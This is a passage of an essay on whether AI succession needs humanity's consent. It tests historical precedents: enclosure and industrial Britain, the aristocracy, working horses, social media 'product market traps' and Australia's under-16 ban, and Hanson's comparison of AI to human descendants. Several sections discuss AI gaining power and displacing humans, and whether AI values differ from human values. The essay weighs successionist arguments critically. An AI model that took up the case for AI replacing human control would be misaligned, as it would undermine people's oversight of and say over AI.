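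The Luddites refused about as clearly as people can, and the state punished refusal too severely for people to bear. The later calm is therefore hard to count as acceptance.

Some people also argued with the machine breakers. In the same month as the Act, someone signing as "An Old Weaver" claimed in a Manchester handbill that machines had made goods cheap and given work to four times as many spinners and weavers. The writer compared the machine breakers to ferrymen who rioted over a new bridge, and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" Barnett's view that harms and benefits matter more than consent has much the same form. It would be easier to accept in this case if all but a few people had benefited.

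### Wages and output, 1780 to 1840

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that most workers gained little for a long time. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage, or what people could buy with their pay, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in an 1845 book.

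No one measured national output at the time, so economic historians have to reconstruct it. Allen started from an estimate for 1830 and worked backward using an index by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which covers only a few years, such as 1780 and 1801. He then divided output by the number of people in work to get output per worker. For wages, he used Charles Feinstein's series of manual workers' average earnings, adjusted for the cost of living.

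Allen explains the gap with a model of the whole economy. New machines made investment very profitable, so income shifted from workers to the owners of capital. In his figures, profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40%. The owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the nineteenth century they had built up enough capital for wages to grow along with output.

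Crafts himself disputes this account. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), he calculates that Allen's method should give a 39% rise in output per worker rather than 46%. He also notes that the 12% figure for wages depends on Feinstein's price index, and that Allen's own index gives 18%. With these corrections, output per worker still grew about twice as fast as wages, though the gap is smaller than Allen reported.

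Crafts also finds that workers' share of national income hardly changed, even though what their wages could buy grew slowly. This was possible because cotton cloth and other British products became cheaper faster than the goods that workers bought. Workers' pay kept up with output over the long run when measured against the price of what they made, but it bought less bread than that comparison suggests, and the price of bread mattered more to a family in 1820.

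Other researchers think wages rose faster. Crafts cites increases of 46.5% from Gregory Clark and 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, although he sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. For *Unreal wages?* (2018), Humphries and Weisdorf collected records of 6,800 payments to men on yearly contracts. Historians had usually estimated yearly incomes by multiplying a day's pay by 250 days, and the contracts imply that this understates what workers earned during the Industrial Revolution. But part of the difference comes from working more days. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300. Workers who earned more by giving up most of their holidays gained less than their incomes suggest.

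The cause of the slow wage growth is also disputed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute it to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down, rather than to capital taking the gains. Allen's model partly supports this, because the pause in wage growth disappears when he removes population growth. Crafts estimates that population growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries, so even a small rise was a fairly good result. If so, machines may have protected many workers from a fall in wages.

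These figures are all averages, so they don't show how stocking knitters or hand weavers fared. They also don't much change the timing of wage growth. By Allen's figures, real wages grew about 0.2% a year for sixty years, so someone who was twenty in 1780 would have been eighty when faster growth began. The Old Weaver was right that machines would eventually make most people richer, but many of his readers died before that happened.

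### How workers and their children changed the terms

Working conditions later changed as well as wages. In 1833 Parliament banned the employment of children under nine in most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban. In 1847 it limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day.

Unions took longer to gain legal recognition. Laws of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay. Parliament repealed them in 1824 but restored many of the restrictions the next year. It allowed peaceful picketing in 1859 and legally recognized unions in 1871, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

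The vote also spread slowly. The Reform Act of 1832 extended it mainly to middle-class men, and many working men in towns could not vote until 1867. Women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928. A knitter who was 20 when the Luddite protests began in 1811 would have been 76 in 1867.

These reforms gave workers a say in how industry treated them, but came too late to give them a say in whether Britain industrialized. Nobody gave the weavers back their trade or reversed most of the enclosures. The reforms still matter for retrospective endorsement, because people who approve of industrialization today usually have in mind the version with weekends and safety laws, which took protest and elections to get. Supporters of the precedent argument who cite this approval are therefore relying partly on the power of ordinary people to change things afterwards.

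David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. This explanation fits the history of unions, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. The law of 1833 is harder to explain this way. Eight-year-olds had no vote or union, and they got protection because reformers and adult workers campaigned for it.

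### People who could not change the terms

British industry affected many people who had no such means of changing it. Enslaved people in the American South grew much of the cotton that British mills spun. Cheap machine-made cloth from Britain took much of the market from Indian spinners and weavers, first abroad and then in India. India sent no members to the Parliament that controlled its trade, and it did not become independent until 1947. An Indian weaver in 1830 was in a worse position than a Lancashire weaver, because neither he nor his children would get a vote on British policy.

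Later generations also live with the results of burning coal, and some of the carbon dioxide from a mill chimney of the 1840s will stay in the air for thousands of years. No one then could have asked for the consent of people not yet born, and hardly anyone understood that burning coal would affect them. People today can reduce their own emissions but have no practical way to remove most of the old ones. Many have also benefited a great deal from industrial wealth and medicine. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood with salt water has probably benefited less than a retired banker in London, so the two could reasonably judge industrialization differently.

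### The aristocracy as a model for humanity

Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance as Britain industrialized. He thinks the aristocrats could have tried to stop industrialization in the eighteenth century, and might have kept their dominance for several more decades if they had. In his view, they didn't because they were individuals with different interests, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the dominance of their class. Most other people gained from the change, so few now regret it. Barnett thinks AI systems could be to humans what those other people were to the aristocracy.

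Beren Millidge, who writes about AI, uses the same history to warn anyone who expects humans to stay in charge by owning the machines. Before industrialization, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, the main form of wealth. They still lost their dominance within a century or two. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and landowners could not easily tell which would succeed. An industrialist could start with a small loan, buy one factory and use the profits to build the next.

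Millidge adds that even small losses compound. If the original owners' share of all wealth falls by 1% in each round of investment, they have about 37% of their original share after a hundred rounds. If it falls by half each time, which he thinks is closer to what has happened historically, they have about 3% after five rounds. They could still be richer in absolute terms, because the economy has grown. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person now than a powerful lord several centuries ago.

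Duvenaud says the aristocrats could see what was happening and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Barnett believes that many of them gained. Neither gives figures, and both could be right about different families.

The comparison shows that a group can own most of an economy and still lose control of it, and that its members can survive the loss. But Britain is a favorable example. French nobles in the 1790s and Russian nobles after 1917 lost their estates, and many were killed.

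The British aristocracy's loss of power during industrialization is a poor precedent for change without consent, because aristocrats had more say than anyone else. They sat in the House of Lords, which could reject any bill until 1911, and their relatives and allies filled much of the House of Commons. They voted for enclosures and railways and eventually, under heavy pressure, for the reforms that reduced their power. Weavers and laborers are a closer parallel to people who have no say in how companies develop AI.

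The people who replaced the aristocrats were also human. A mill owner needed the same food and clean water as a duke, wanted the same courts to protect his property, and might marry his daughter to the duke's son. AI systems might want some of the same things, such as courts that enforce contracts, but they would not need farmland for food. Barnett also assumes that AI systems will have interests that count morally, as the interests of peasants did. If they have none, their gains could not make up for human losses in the way that peasants' gains made up for the aristocrats' losses.

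### The working horses of the United States

The number of working horses in the United States fell from about 21 million to about 3 million as engines replaced them. Engines had long been competing with horses by then. In the Manchester handbill of 1812, the Old Weaver pointed out that a ten-horsepower steam engine "saves the food of ten horses" for people to use. The Old Weaver meant this as good news, and it was good news for hungry weavers.

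The number of horses fell without anyone wanting to be rid of them. A farmer who bought a tractor had no reason to keep feeding a team, so he sold the old horses and didn't breed new ones. This supports Duvenaud's worry that people may fare badly once no one needs their work. He imagines a future government that objects to a few families using an acre of land when machines could do far more with it. The decline of horses also shows that new machines don't always create new jobs for those they replace. Most horses had little other work to do, whereas people who left hand weaving could learn to mind a power loom or drive a train.

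But horses lacked most of what protected British workers. They could not strike or vote, and the owners of other animals were unlikely to organize on their behalf. Horses also could not own property, including the tractors that replaced them, whereas people currently own the AI systems that might take over their work. Farmers decided whether horses would breed, while people make that choice for themselves. The comparison between horses and humans becomes close only if humans first lose their property and political influence, as forecasts of gradual disempowerment suggest they might.

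The replacement of horses by machines is a weak precedent for replacing humans without their consent. Horses could not give or refuse consent, so no one wronged them by failing to ask for it. A successionist who compares humans to horses has to explain why the human ability to consent should make no difference.

### The four questions for industrial Britain

No one decided on industrialization as a whole, but Parliament and the larger landowners decided on some of its main parts. They passed the enclosure acts, rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and made destroying the new machines punishable by death. Inventors, mill owners, and customers who bought the cheaper cloth made most of the other decisions.

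A large landowner could refuse an enclosure. A smallholder could object but could be overruled, and commoners without land could not refuse. A weaver could decline factory work if he had another way to make a living, but he could not stop the price of cloth from falling. Luddites who tried to stop the machines risked hanging. Indian weavers and people born later had no way to refuse industrialization.

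Over about a century, British workers changed much of how industry treated them, but they could not bring back their old trades. Britain could in principle have abandoned its factories early on, but that became much harder once its population grew far beyond what the old economy could feed. The warming from its coal will outlast any change in policy.

Many people remained to judge the result of industrialization. Some who had worked in the mills as children lived to see better wages and legal unions, and could compare the later conditions with the earlier ones. Most of their descendants would not want to go back. The Luddites hanged at York did not live to judge the result, and neither did the many workers who died before wages rose.

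## The internet

People joined the internet one at a time, and most had to do something to join, such as buying a modem or clicking to accept a company's terms. This makes it the strongest case for consent through use, the idea that people agree to a technology by choosing to use it. If using the internet does count as consent, successionists can't cite it in the precedent argument as a change that lacked consent. They might not mind, because people are choosing to use AI too, and the same reasoning would suggest that they are agreeing to whatever AI brings.

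### The public decisions behind it

The US government paid for the early internet. In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency began linking computers at universities and laboratories, and in the 1980s the National Science Foundation built a faster network for researchers. The foundation's rules kept most commercial traffic off it. Congress loosened this restriction in 1992, and in 1995 the foundation retired its network and left private companies to carry the traffic.

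Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, by 414 votes to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate. The act's main purpose was to increase competition among telephone and cable companies, but one provision, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Today's large social media companies depend on this protection, although none of them existed when Congress voted.

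The internet therefore had more political authorization than farming, which had none, and its authorization was more democratic than enclosure's, since nearly all American adults could vote in the 1990s. But Congress voted on telephone competition and research networks, not on whether teenagers should carry a feed of videos in their pockets, a choice hardly anyone could have described at the time. People outside the United States had no representation in Congress, just as Indian weavers had none in Parliament.

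About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Another 2 billion are offline, but few of them are offline by choice. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Almost everyone lives within reach of a mobile network, but in the least developed countries a basic data plan costs about 6% of average income. The head of the agency, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, warns that "being offline means being shut out of countless opportunities." If so, many people who go online have a strong reason to, whether or not they like what the internet has done to the world.

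### What people agree to by signing up

Someone who joined Facebook in 2007 to share holiday photos did so freely and knew roughly what she was getting. She did not know that the site would later become a major source of political news, or that advertising would move online and leave her local newspaper without enough money to survive. It would be a stretch to say she consented to the newspaper's closure by joining the site.

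People who never joined also live with the results. A man who has never used social media still loses the newspaper, and he may miss a party because the host announced it only online. This is a problem for the idea that use is consent, because social media changed his life without his using it.

A defender could answer that most people joined and would leave if they disliked the result. Economists often infer from people's use of a product that they are better off for having it. A group of economists tested this inference on social media and found that it fails for many users.

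### Experiments with TikTok and Instagram

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to give up a platform for four weeks. The *American Economic Review* published the study in December 2025. The researchers recruited students through a survey company in the summer of 2023. After removing people who failed attention checks or disagreed with their own final answers, they had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users. Their Instagram sample was smaller, with 235 users and 25 non-users. The students came from 365 universities and were 21 years old on average.

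The researchers gave each student a series of choices between keeping the account and deactivating it for a sum between $0 and $200, until they had narrowed her price to a $20 range. They also gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would set a payment, and a student selected for the study would get that payment for deactivating if it was above her price. Otherwise, she would keep her account and get nothing. Exaggerating her price could not raise the payment, but it could make her miss a deal she would have liked.

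In the first round, where everyone else would keep their accounts, TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to quit and Instagram users wanted $47. About nine in ten users of each platform wanted some payment. By the usual economic standard, the students benefited from both free apps.

The researchers then asked each student to choose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students at the university deactivate their accounts together. Students who preferred the group deactivation then had to say how much money they would turn down to get it. If a student refused $40 in exchange for leaving the TikTok accounts active, the deactivation was worth at least $40 to her.

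On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for everyone to quit, including themselves, and Instagram users would pay $6. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay more, $65 on average, for others to stop using it. Their answers are direct evidence that a service can harm people who never agreed to it.

### Why people join something they would rather not have

The same student can want $55 to leave TikTok and also be willing to pay for it to disappear, because she would miss out if she quit while her friends stayed, but not if everyone quit.

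Bursztyn and colleagues express this with a small model. Let X be the share of other people who use a platform. Using it is worth u(1, X) to a person, and staying off it is worth u(0, X). The scale starts from a world in which no one uses it, so u(0, 0) = 0. A person is in what they call a product market trap when

u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0

Over the four weeks, the average TikTok user in the study was $24 worse off than if the app didn't exist. But using it was worth $55 more to her than being the only one to quit, so quitting alone would have left her $79 worse off. A sensible person therefore keeps the app. Her friends do the same, and each one who stays makes it a little harder for the others to leave.

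No one in this story is irrational or addicted, although some real users may be. When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that 76% of this group on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave it as their main reason.

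The brief also describes how such a trap forms. The first people to join a platform usually like it for its own sake, since they would miss hardly anyone by staying away. As it grows, staying away becomes lonelier, and more of the new users join for that reason. So joining is better evidence of approval from the thousandth user than from the billionth, and user counts are a particularly poor measure of consent to a service that nearly everyone uses.

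If students agreed to quit together, someone might need to enforce the agreement. When the researchers told students to suppose that everyone else at their university had also received an offer to quit, TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave and Instagram users $37, which suggests that many would be tempted to break such an agreement. The rest of the world would still be using the apps, and some students may have liked the idea of being among the few on campus who knew what was happening on them. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organizes group breaks from social media, so they have a financial interest in the problem they describe.

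People's behavior after they join can also be misleading. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, a 2026 paper, models users who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. If enough of them do this, their real opinion disappears from the platform, and they end up worse off than if they had all been honest.

### People also gain, and regret is cheap

One reply is that people gain a great deal from the internet, and the students' answers support this. Two-fifths of TikTok users and just over half of Instagram users did not want a shutdown even if everyone took part, and the typical Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept one. In the same experiment on map apps, users valued the apps highly, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. Social media is also only part of the internet, and few of the people who would prefer a world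 without Instagram would also give up email or online banking.

A person can also tell a survey that she wishes Instagram did not exist, lose nothing by saying so, and open the app again a minute later. The experiment attached money to the answers, which only partly solves this problem. The group shutdown would have happened only if the researchers had recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never came close. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their wording may have approached the boundary of deception. Still, Instagram respondents put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were also more eager for it.

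The students who took part were probably more critical of the platforms than most. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the study. Among the Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. Across both groups, a little under half preferred this.

The TikTok results are less consistent. 60% of TikTok users made choices about money that implied they wanted the four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps some wanted the app back after a month off with their friends. It would be too strong to say that most young people want social media gone.

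But the reply doesn't support the claim that use is consent. For a large minority of these students, at least, using a service doesn't show that they accept its existence. The benefits of the internet may well justify it, but that justification comes from weighing gains against losses, as Barnett prefers to do with AI. The number of people who signed up adds little to it.

### Australia's ban for children under 16

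A government can try to move people together out of a trap that they can't leave one by one. Australia's Parliament passed a law in 2024 that requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, among others. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

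The ban's early effects are modest. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Xinhua reports that the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children noticed little or no change in their wellbeing.

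Many children didn't need to evade the ban, because about half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. In a separate study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months in, and some had fake accounts or borrowed someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained in June that too many children were still on social media and the ban was too easy to avoid, as the South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, says the ban affected 1.5 million teen accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. Fewer children may have been affected, since one child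 can have several accounts or open a new one.

The more interesting result for the theory of the trap is that children's beliefs about their peers changed. Before the ban, 43.3% agreed that children their age without social media were missing out, and three months later 36.3% did. The share who thought that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. The theory predicts these changes if leaving becomes easier when others leave too. But the survey had no comparison group of children without a ban, so publicity about the law alone could have caused some of the change.

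The ban also had a downside, because it gave children who were not supposed to have accounts a reason to hide them. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Other governments have not waited for longer-term results. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had taken steps toward similar laws, according to Xinhua.

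Like the British factory laws, these laws are corrections after the fact, but they came faster. Instagram was 15 years old when Australia's ban began, whereas cotton workers waited most of a lifetime for protection. Adults again decided for people who could not vote. About two-thirds of Australian parents at least somewhat supported the ban, but the eSafety Commissioner had not yet asked children whether they supported it. Some children presumably felt trapped by social media and were relieved. Others lost something they liked without being asked, and critics of the technology also complain that people were not asked before it was introduced.

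### The four questions for the internet

Congress and US government agencies made some of the decisions that created the internet, and companies made many more. Users decided whether to join. No one chose the combined result, and Congress could not have foreseen most of it in 1996.

A person can refuse an app but may lose touch with friends who use it. Refusing the internet altogether is much harder in a country where employers and banks expect everyone to be online. Many of the 2 billion people offline have never had the chance to accept or refuse it, and no individual could choose to live in a world without it.

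Some of the changes the internet brought can be undone. Users can delete their accounts, and legislatures can set age limits, although Australia's experience suggests enforcing them will take time. Closed newspapers rarely reopen. Shutting down the whole internet would now do enormous damage, because hospitals and payment systems rely on it.

Nearly everyone affected by the internet is still alive to judge it, which was not true of farming or early industry. People over about 40 remember life before the internet and can compare the two. Teenagers don't have that memory, but they will be able to vote in a few years and may be better judges of growing up with a phone.

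### Using a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot to check a letter has agreed to that use of it, and if she keeps coming back, she presumably finds it helpful. Her use is good evidence against any claim that companies are forcing AI on everyone. It also suggests that she would lose something if chatbots were taken away.

A student's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that she is glad chatbots exist. She might use one mainly because her classmates do and she is afraid of falling behind. She could be right to use one even if she would prefer that no one had them. Many students kept TikTok despite a similar preference. Experiments on social media can't show how many people feel this way about AI.

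Using a chatbot is even weaker evidence that someone agrees to be replaced. A company may spend a user's subscription fee on building systems that could one day take over most human work, but paying for a service does not mean agreeing to everything the seller does with the money. A driver who buys gasoline contributes to climate change without consenting to the flooding of anyone's house, including her own. The user's choice would count as consent to AI succession only if it were about succession, she understood it, and she could refuse. Canceling her subscription would not let her refuse, because development would continue anyway. People who want the public to have a say, such as the journalist Sigal Samuel, would therefore have to ask the public about replacement directly.

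## The replacement of each generation by the next

Every generation gives way to the next, whether or not it approves of how its children will live. A devout couple may raise a son who leaves their church, and a farmer may leave his land to a daughter who sells it. The parents have no veto, and after they die the next generation holds all the power. This is the most general precedent a successionist can cite, since it doesn't depend on any particular technology. It also supports the successionist's case better than farming or industrialization does, because those changes involved serious wrongs, while hardly anyone thinks the young wrong the old by outliving them.

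The computer scientist Richard Sutton describes AI systems as humanity's offspring, and the economist Robin Hanson bases a historical argument on the same comparison. If Hanson is right, people who want AI successors to require humanity's approval are asking for a power that no earlier generation had over its descendants.

### Hanson's three trends

Hanson made the argument in a short reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had written about the danger of machines smarter than people. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a forum post, reproduces the reply along with readers' responses.

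He starts with capacity, or people's total power to do things, which has grown throughout history. For a long time this growth mainly supported more people, and lately it has also made each person richer. Growth has also sped up, mostly in a few big jumps when primates became humans, humans took up farming, and farming gave way to industry. People's values have changed along with their capacity, and faster when capacity grew faster. Many of the early changes in values were genetic, while most are now cultural.

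Change has sped up but lifespans have not become shorter, so a single life now contains more change. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases debates in which Hanson defended these ideas. In one, Hanson says that the economy doubles about every 15 years, whereas a few hundred years ago it took about 1,000 years. Over sixty years, an economy grows by about 4% at the older rate and becomes sixteen times as large at the newer one. A grandmother in the slower economy would have found her grandchildren's lives familiar, but in the faster one she shares the world with younger people who can do far more than she can and may want things she dislikes, so the generations have more to fight about.

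Hanson thinks AI changes little about how each generation replaces the last. Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that machines better than humans at science and strategy might destroy what humans value, and Hanson rewrites their passage with "descendants" in place of "machines." The warning still makes sense. He concludes that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat," because the conflict comes from their greater capacity and different values.

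The substitution shows that powerful descendants could be dangerous whatever their bodies are like, but it doesn't show that the danger is equally likely in both cases. A warning that someone has a key to your house makes sense whether that person is a stranger or your daughter, but you would probably worry less if it were your daughter.

In a 2026 essay, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to seven common worries about AI, including lost jobs and a growing sense that the world is strange. He argues that most of them are really worries about the future, which AI would only bring closer. He writes that descendants have always become able to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and have always changed their values even when the ancestors disapproved. Ancestors made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects the pattern to continue with AI, and says preventing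 it would require unprecedented powers over descendants.

### "Value totalitarianism"

Parents have long tried to pass on their values, with what Hanson calls "modest success." Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted more certainty. They hoped for AI with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, a formal rule that ranks outcomes by preference. They also wanted the world to slow down until researchers knew how to build such AI.

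Hanson calls this value totalitarianism. Political totalitarians control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change, even if the economy suffers. He says value totalitarians would control everything that affects values and hold back growth in capacity until their control was complete. He compares this to brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they were taught.

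Hanson also doubts that value totalitarianism would work. AI with a transparent design would have to arrive early and compete well with other kinds. Every team would also have to give its AI good values, or the first team to succeed would have to do so and stop all the others. Today's large language models do not fit this plan, because they learn from huge amounts of text and nobody writes out their goals as a formula. Stopping every other team would take global power, which Hanson does not want anyone to have. Still, he admits that people should consider the plan as one of their options.

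Hanson is right to worry about a body powerful enough to stop every AI project on Earth. It would govern people who had never agreed to it, so anyone who objects to AI succession for lack of consent would need to get consent for that body too. But "totalitarianism" is too strong a word for many milder measures, since a country can ban a dangerous AI system without deciding what its citizens' children may believe.

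Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, responded that the comparison with brainwashing has its own problem. Suppose one method of building AI produces systems that are friendly to humans and another produces systems that are not. A critic could accuse the developers of brainwashing the AI whichever method they chose, because either choice determines what the AI will be like. Developers who chose the easier method without looking at the results would be open to the same accusation.

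Hanson could answer that he mainly objects to fixing values forever. According to Lantz, Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that it would have been bad if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. Grace replied that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted at the time. There are also many options between controlling the future permanently and not trying to influence it. One reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post about their debate, thought that a civilization with a billion years ahead of it could spend more than the next ten years on this question before letting evolution take over. Such a pause would keep options open, provided it eventually ended.

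### Whether AI systems are descendants

In a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson calls AI systems "literally our descendants." He uses "genes" for anything that codes for the behavior of a person and their descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. AI systems learn human culture, including its music, laws and jokes, and will pass some of it on to the systems they help build.

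He compares people who want to stop this to someone who would ban space travel because people living in space might one day outnumber those on Earth. He thinks the ban makes little sense while everyone lives on Earth, because the people in space would descend from people living here now. He argues that AI is likewise no one's rival until it exists, and that evolution favors creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones.

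Bensinger objects that someone could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child, but we would not treat either like a child. Anyone who compares AI to children has to show that it resembles them in the ways that matter.

Hanson's own definition supports this objection. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a descendant as any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to produce more things like itself. He accepts that this includes novels, computer viruses and pebbles that move because someone kicked other pebbles into them. Being a descendant in this sense is not a reason for us to step aside, since nobody would give up their place in the world for a pebble. Hanson says that some descendants deserve more support than others, such as those that inherit more from us and are likely to last. But he also prefers descendants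 that do the least harm to other descendants. An AI that wiped out humanity would do very badly by that standard, because it would destroy all our human descendants.

Several readers asked why anyone should care about descendants in this broad sense. People love particular children, and many also care about humanity because of what humans have in common. Evolutionary theory can explain which kinds of creatures tend to spread, but not what a parent ought to want.

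### How far human values have changed

Hanson's critics also argue that human values have stayed within a fairly narrow range, and that AI's values might fall outside it. One reader of his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon joked that human generations have quarreled over relatively trivial things, such as which god to worship and which enemies to kill, but that none wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in his debate with Hanson. By Lantz's account, Mowshowitz would be mostly fine with a civilization that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he does not share them.

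Hanson thinks the range is wide. Lantz has him list changes that would have upset people in the ancient world: we no longer worship their gods or defer to our elders, and we care more about romance than about duty to family. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses the point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in their book that advanced AI would kill everyone. He summarizes their case as the claim that how a mind developed reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. He thinks this proves too much, because it would apply equally to human descendants, whom culture can also change a great deal.

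We can check part of this dispute against existing AI systems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 language models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored the models and the people on the same ten values, such as tradition and self-direction. They then measured how far each model was from each country, combining the gap between their average values with any difference in how much the values varied within each.

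The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from the country closest to them. About 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

This fits poorly with Hanson's claim that AI systems inherit our values, but the models do not look completely alien either. The larger commercial models mostly resembled people who value novelty, power and independence, a type that includes about one person in ten. But the scales cover only human values, so they could not detect a wish that no human has. A model's answers to survey questions may also be a poor guide to what it would do with real power.

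Another reader of Hanson's reply accepted that values change, but noted that descendants have seldom had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Usually the desire is missing, since a healthy adult can usually overpower an elderly parent. The farmers who almost completely replaced the foragers of Denmark were mostly other people's descendants, so that case is a weak counterexample and supports a fear of powerful strangers more than a fear of children. Hanson could still say that AI won't have this desire, but that would be a prediction about AI, which the history of human generations cannot settle.

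Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks Hanson has noticed something important but may exaggerate how much human values have changed. He doubts that ancient Greeks or foragers would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson supposes, if they had time to reflect on them. Aristotle defended slavery, for example, but a patient conversation might have convinced him that he was wrong. If so, he would eventually have approved of its abolition.

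Hanson can't easily accept this explanation, because he thinks arguments play only a small part in changing values. Suppose he is right, and the Greeks would have hated our values even after careful thought. Carlsmith points out that we should then expect to hate our descendants' values too, which seems like a reason to control the future more. Nearly any successors would be glad to have the values they have, so the fact that we are glad the Greeks didn't control us does not answer this point. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what future people will value, and thinks Hanson is right to connect that unease with AI.

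He is more critical of Hanson's claims about AI itself. AI companies may train their systems to fit into a human economy, but those systems won't necessarily share human values. Laws that protect people from violence might also stop working if AI systems held most of the physical power.

### AI systems compared with children

Assessing Bensinger's objection requires comparing AI with children more closely. People usually choose whether to have a child, although many women in the past had little say. No one asks the neighbors for their consent, even though the child may one day help outvote them. The neighbors can accept this partly because they may have children too, so every family has a chance to shape the next generation. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and most people have no similar influence over it.

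AI successors would come closer to children in this respect if people adopted them one at a time. A reader of *Alignment and succession* imagines people who find an AI so compassionate and poetic that they let it continue as their descendant instead of having children. Another reader feels no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AI. Either reader can decline to have children for these reasons, but can't make that choice for a neighbor who wants grandchildren.

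Human generations also overlap. In his essay on the original contract, Hume contrasted people with silkworms and butterflies, whose generations replace each other all at once. If humans did the same, each generation could agree on its own government. But people die and are born every hour, so newcomers have to fit into a society that already has laws. Hume used this to explain why the young can't choose their government, but overlap also protects the old. Children take about two decades to gain much power, and by then most of them love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have reason to pay for pensions and keep laws that protect frail people.

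Developers could introduce AI slowly enough to create a similar overlap. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very different. A sudden takeover would seem more like an alien invasion. But AI systems have no old age to prepare for, and they can multiply much faster than people. Hanson expects wages to fall well below what humans need to live on once AI can do nearly all human work, and he advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs. Parents have not normally needed insurance against such competition from their children. AI systems would depend on people only until machines could run the power plants and chip factories, so the mutual dependence between generations would be hard to reproduce.

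AI also lacks the biology that gives parents and children common needs, and that gave mill owners and dukes common needs too. Hanson regards DNA as only a temporary way of storing what a lineage passes on. Culture can replace some of what DNA does, but a system that has read about thirst doesn't need water. The AI most like a human would be a working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that such a copy would start out with human values, while developers have to find a way to give them to other kinds of AI. The copy still would not need water or clean air.

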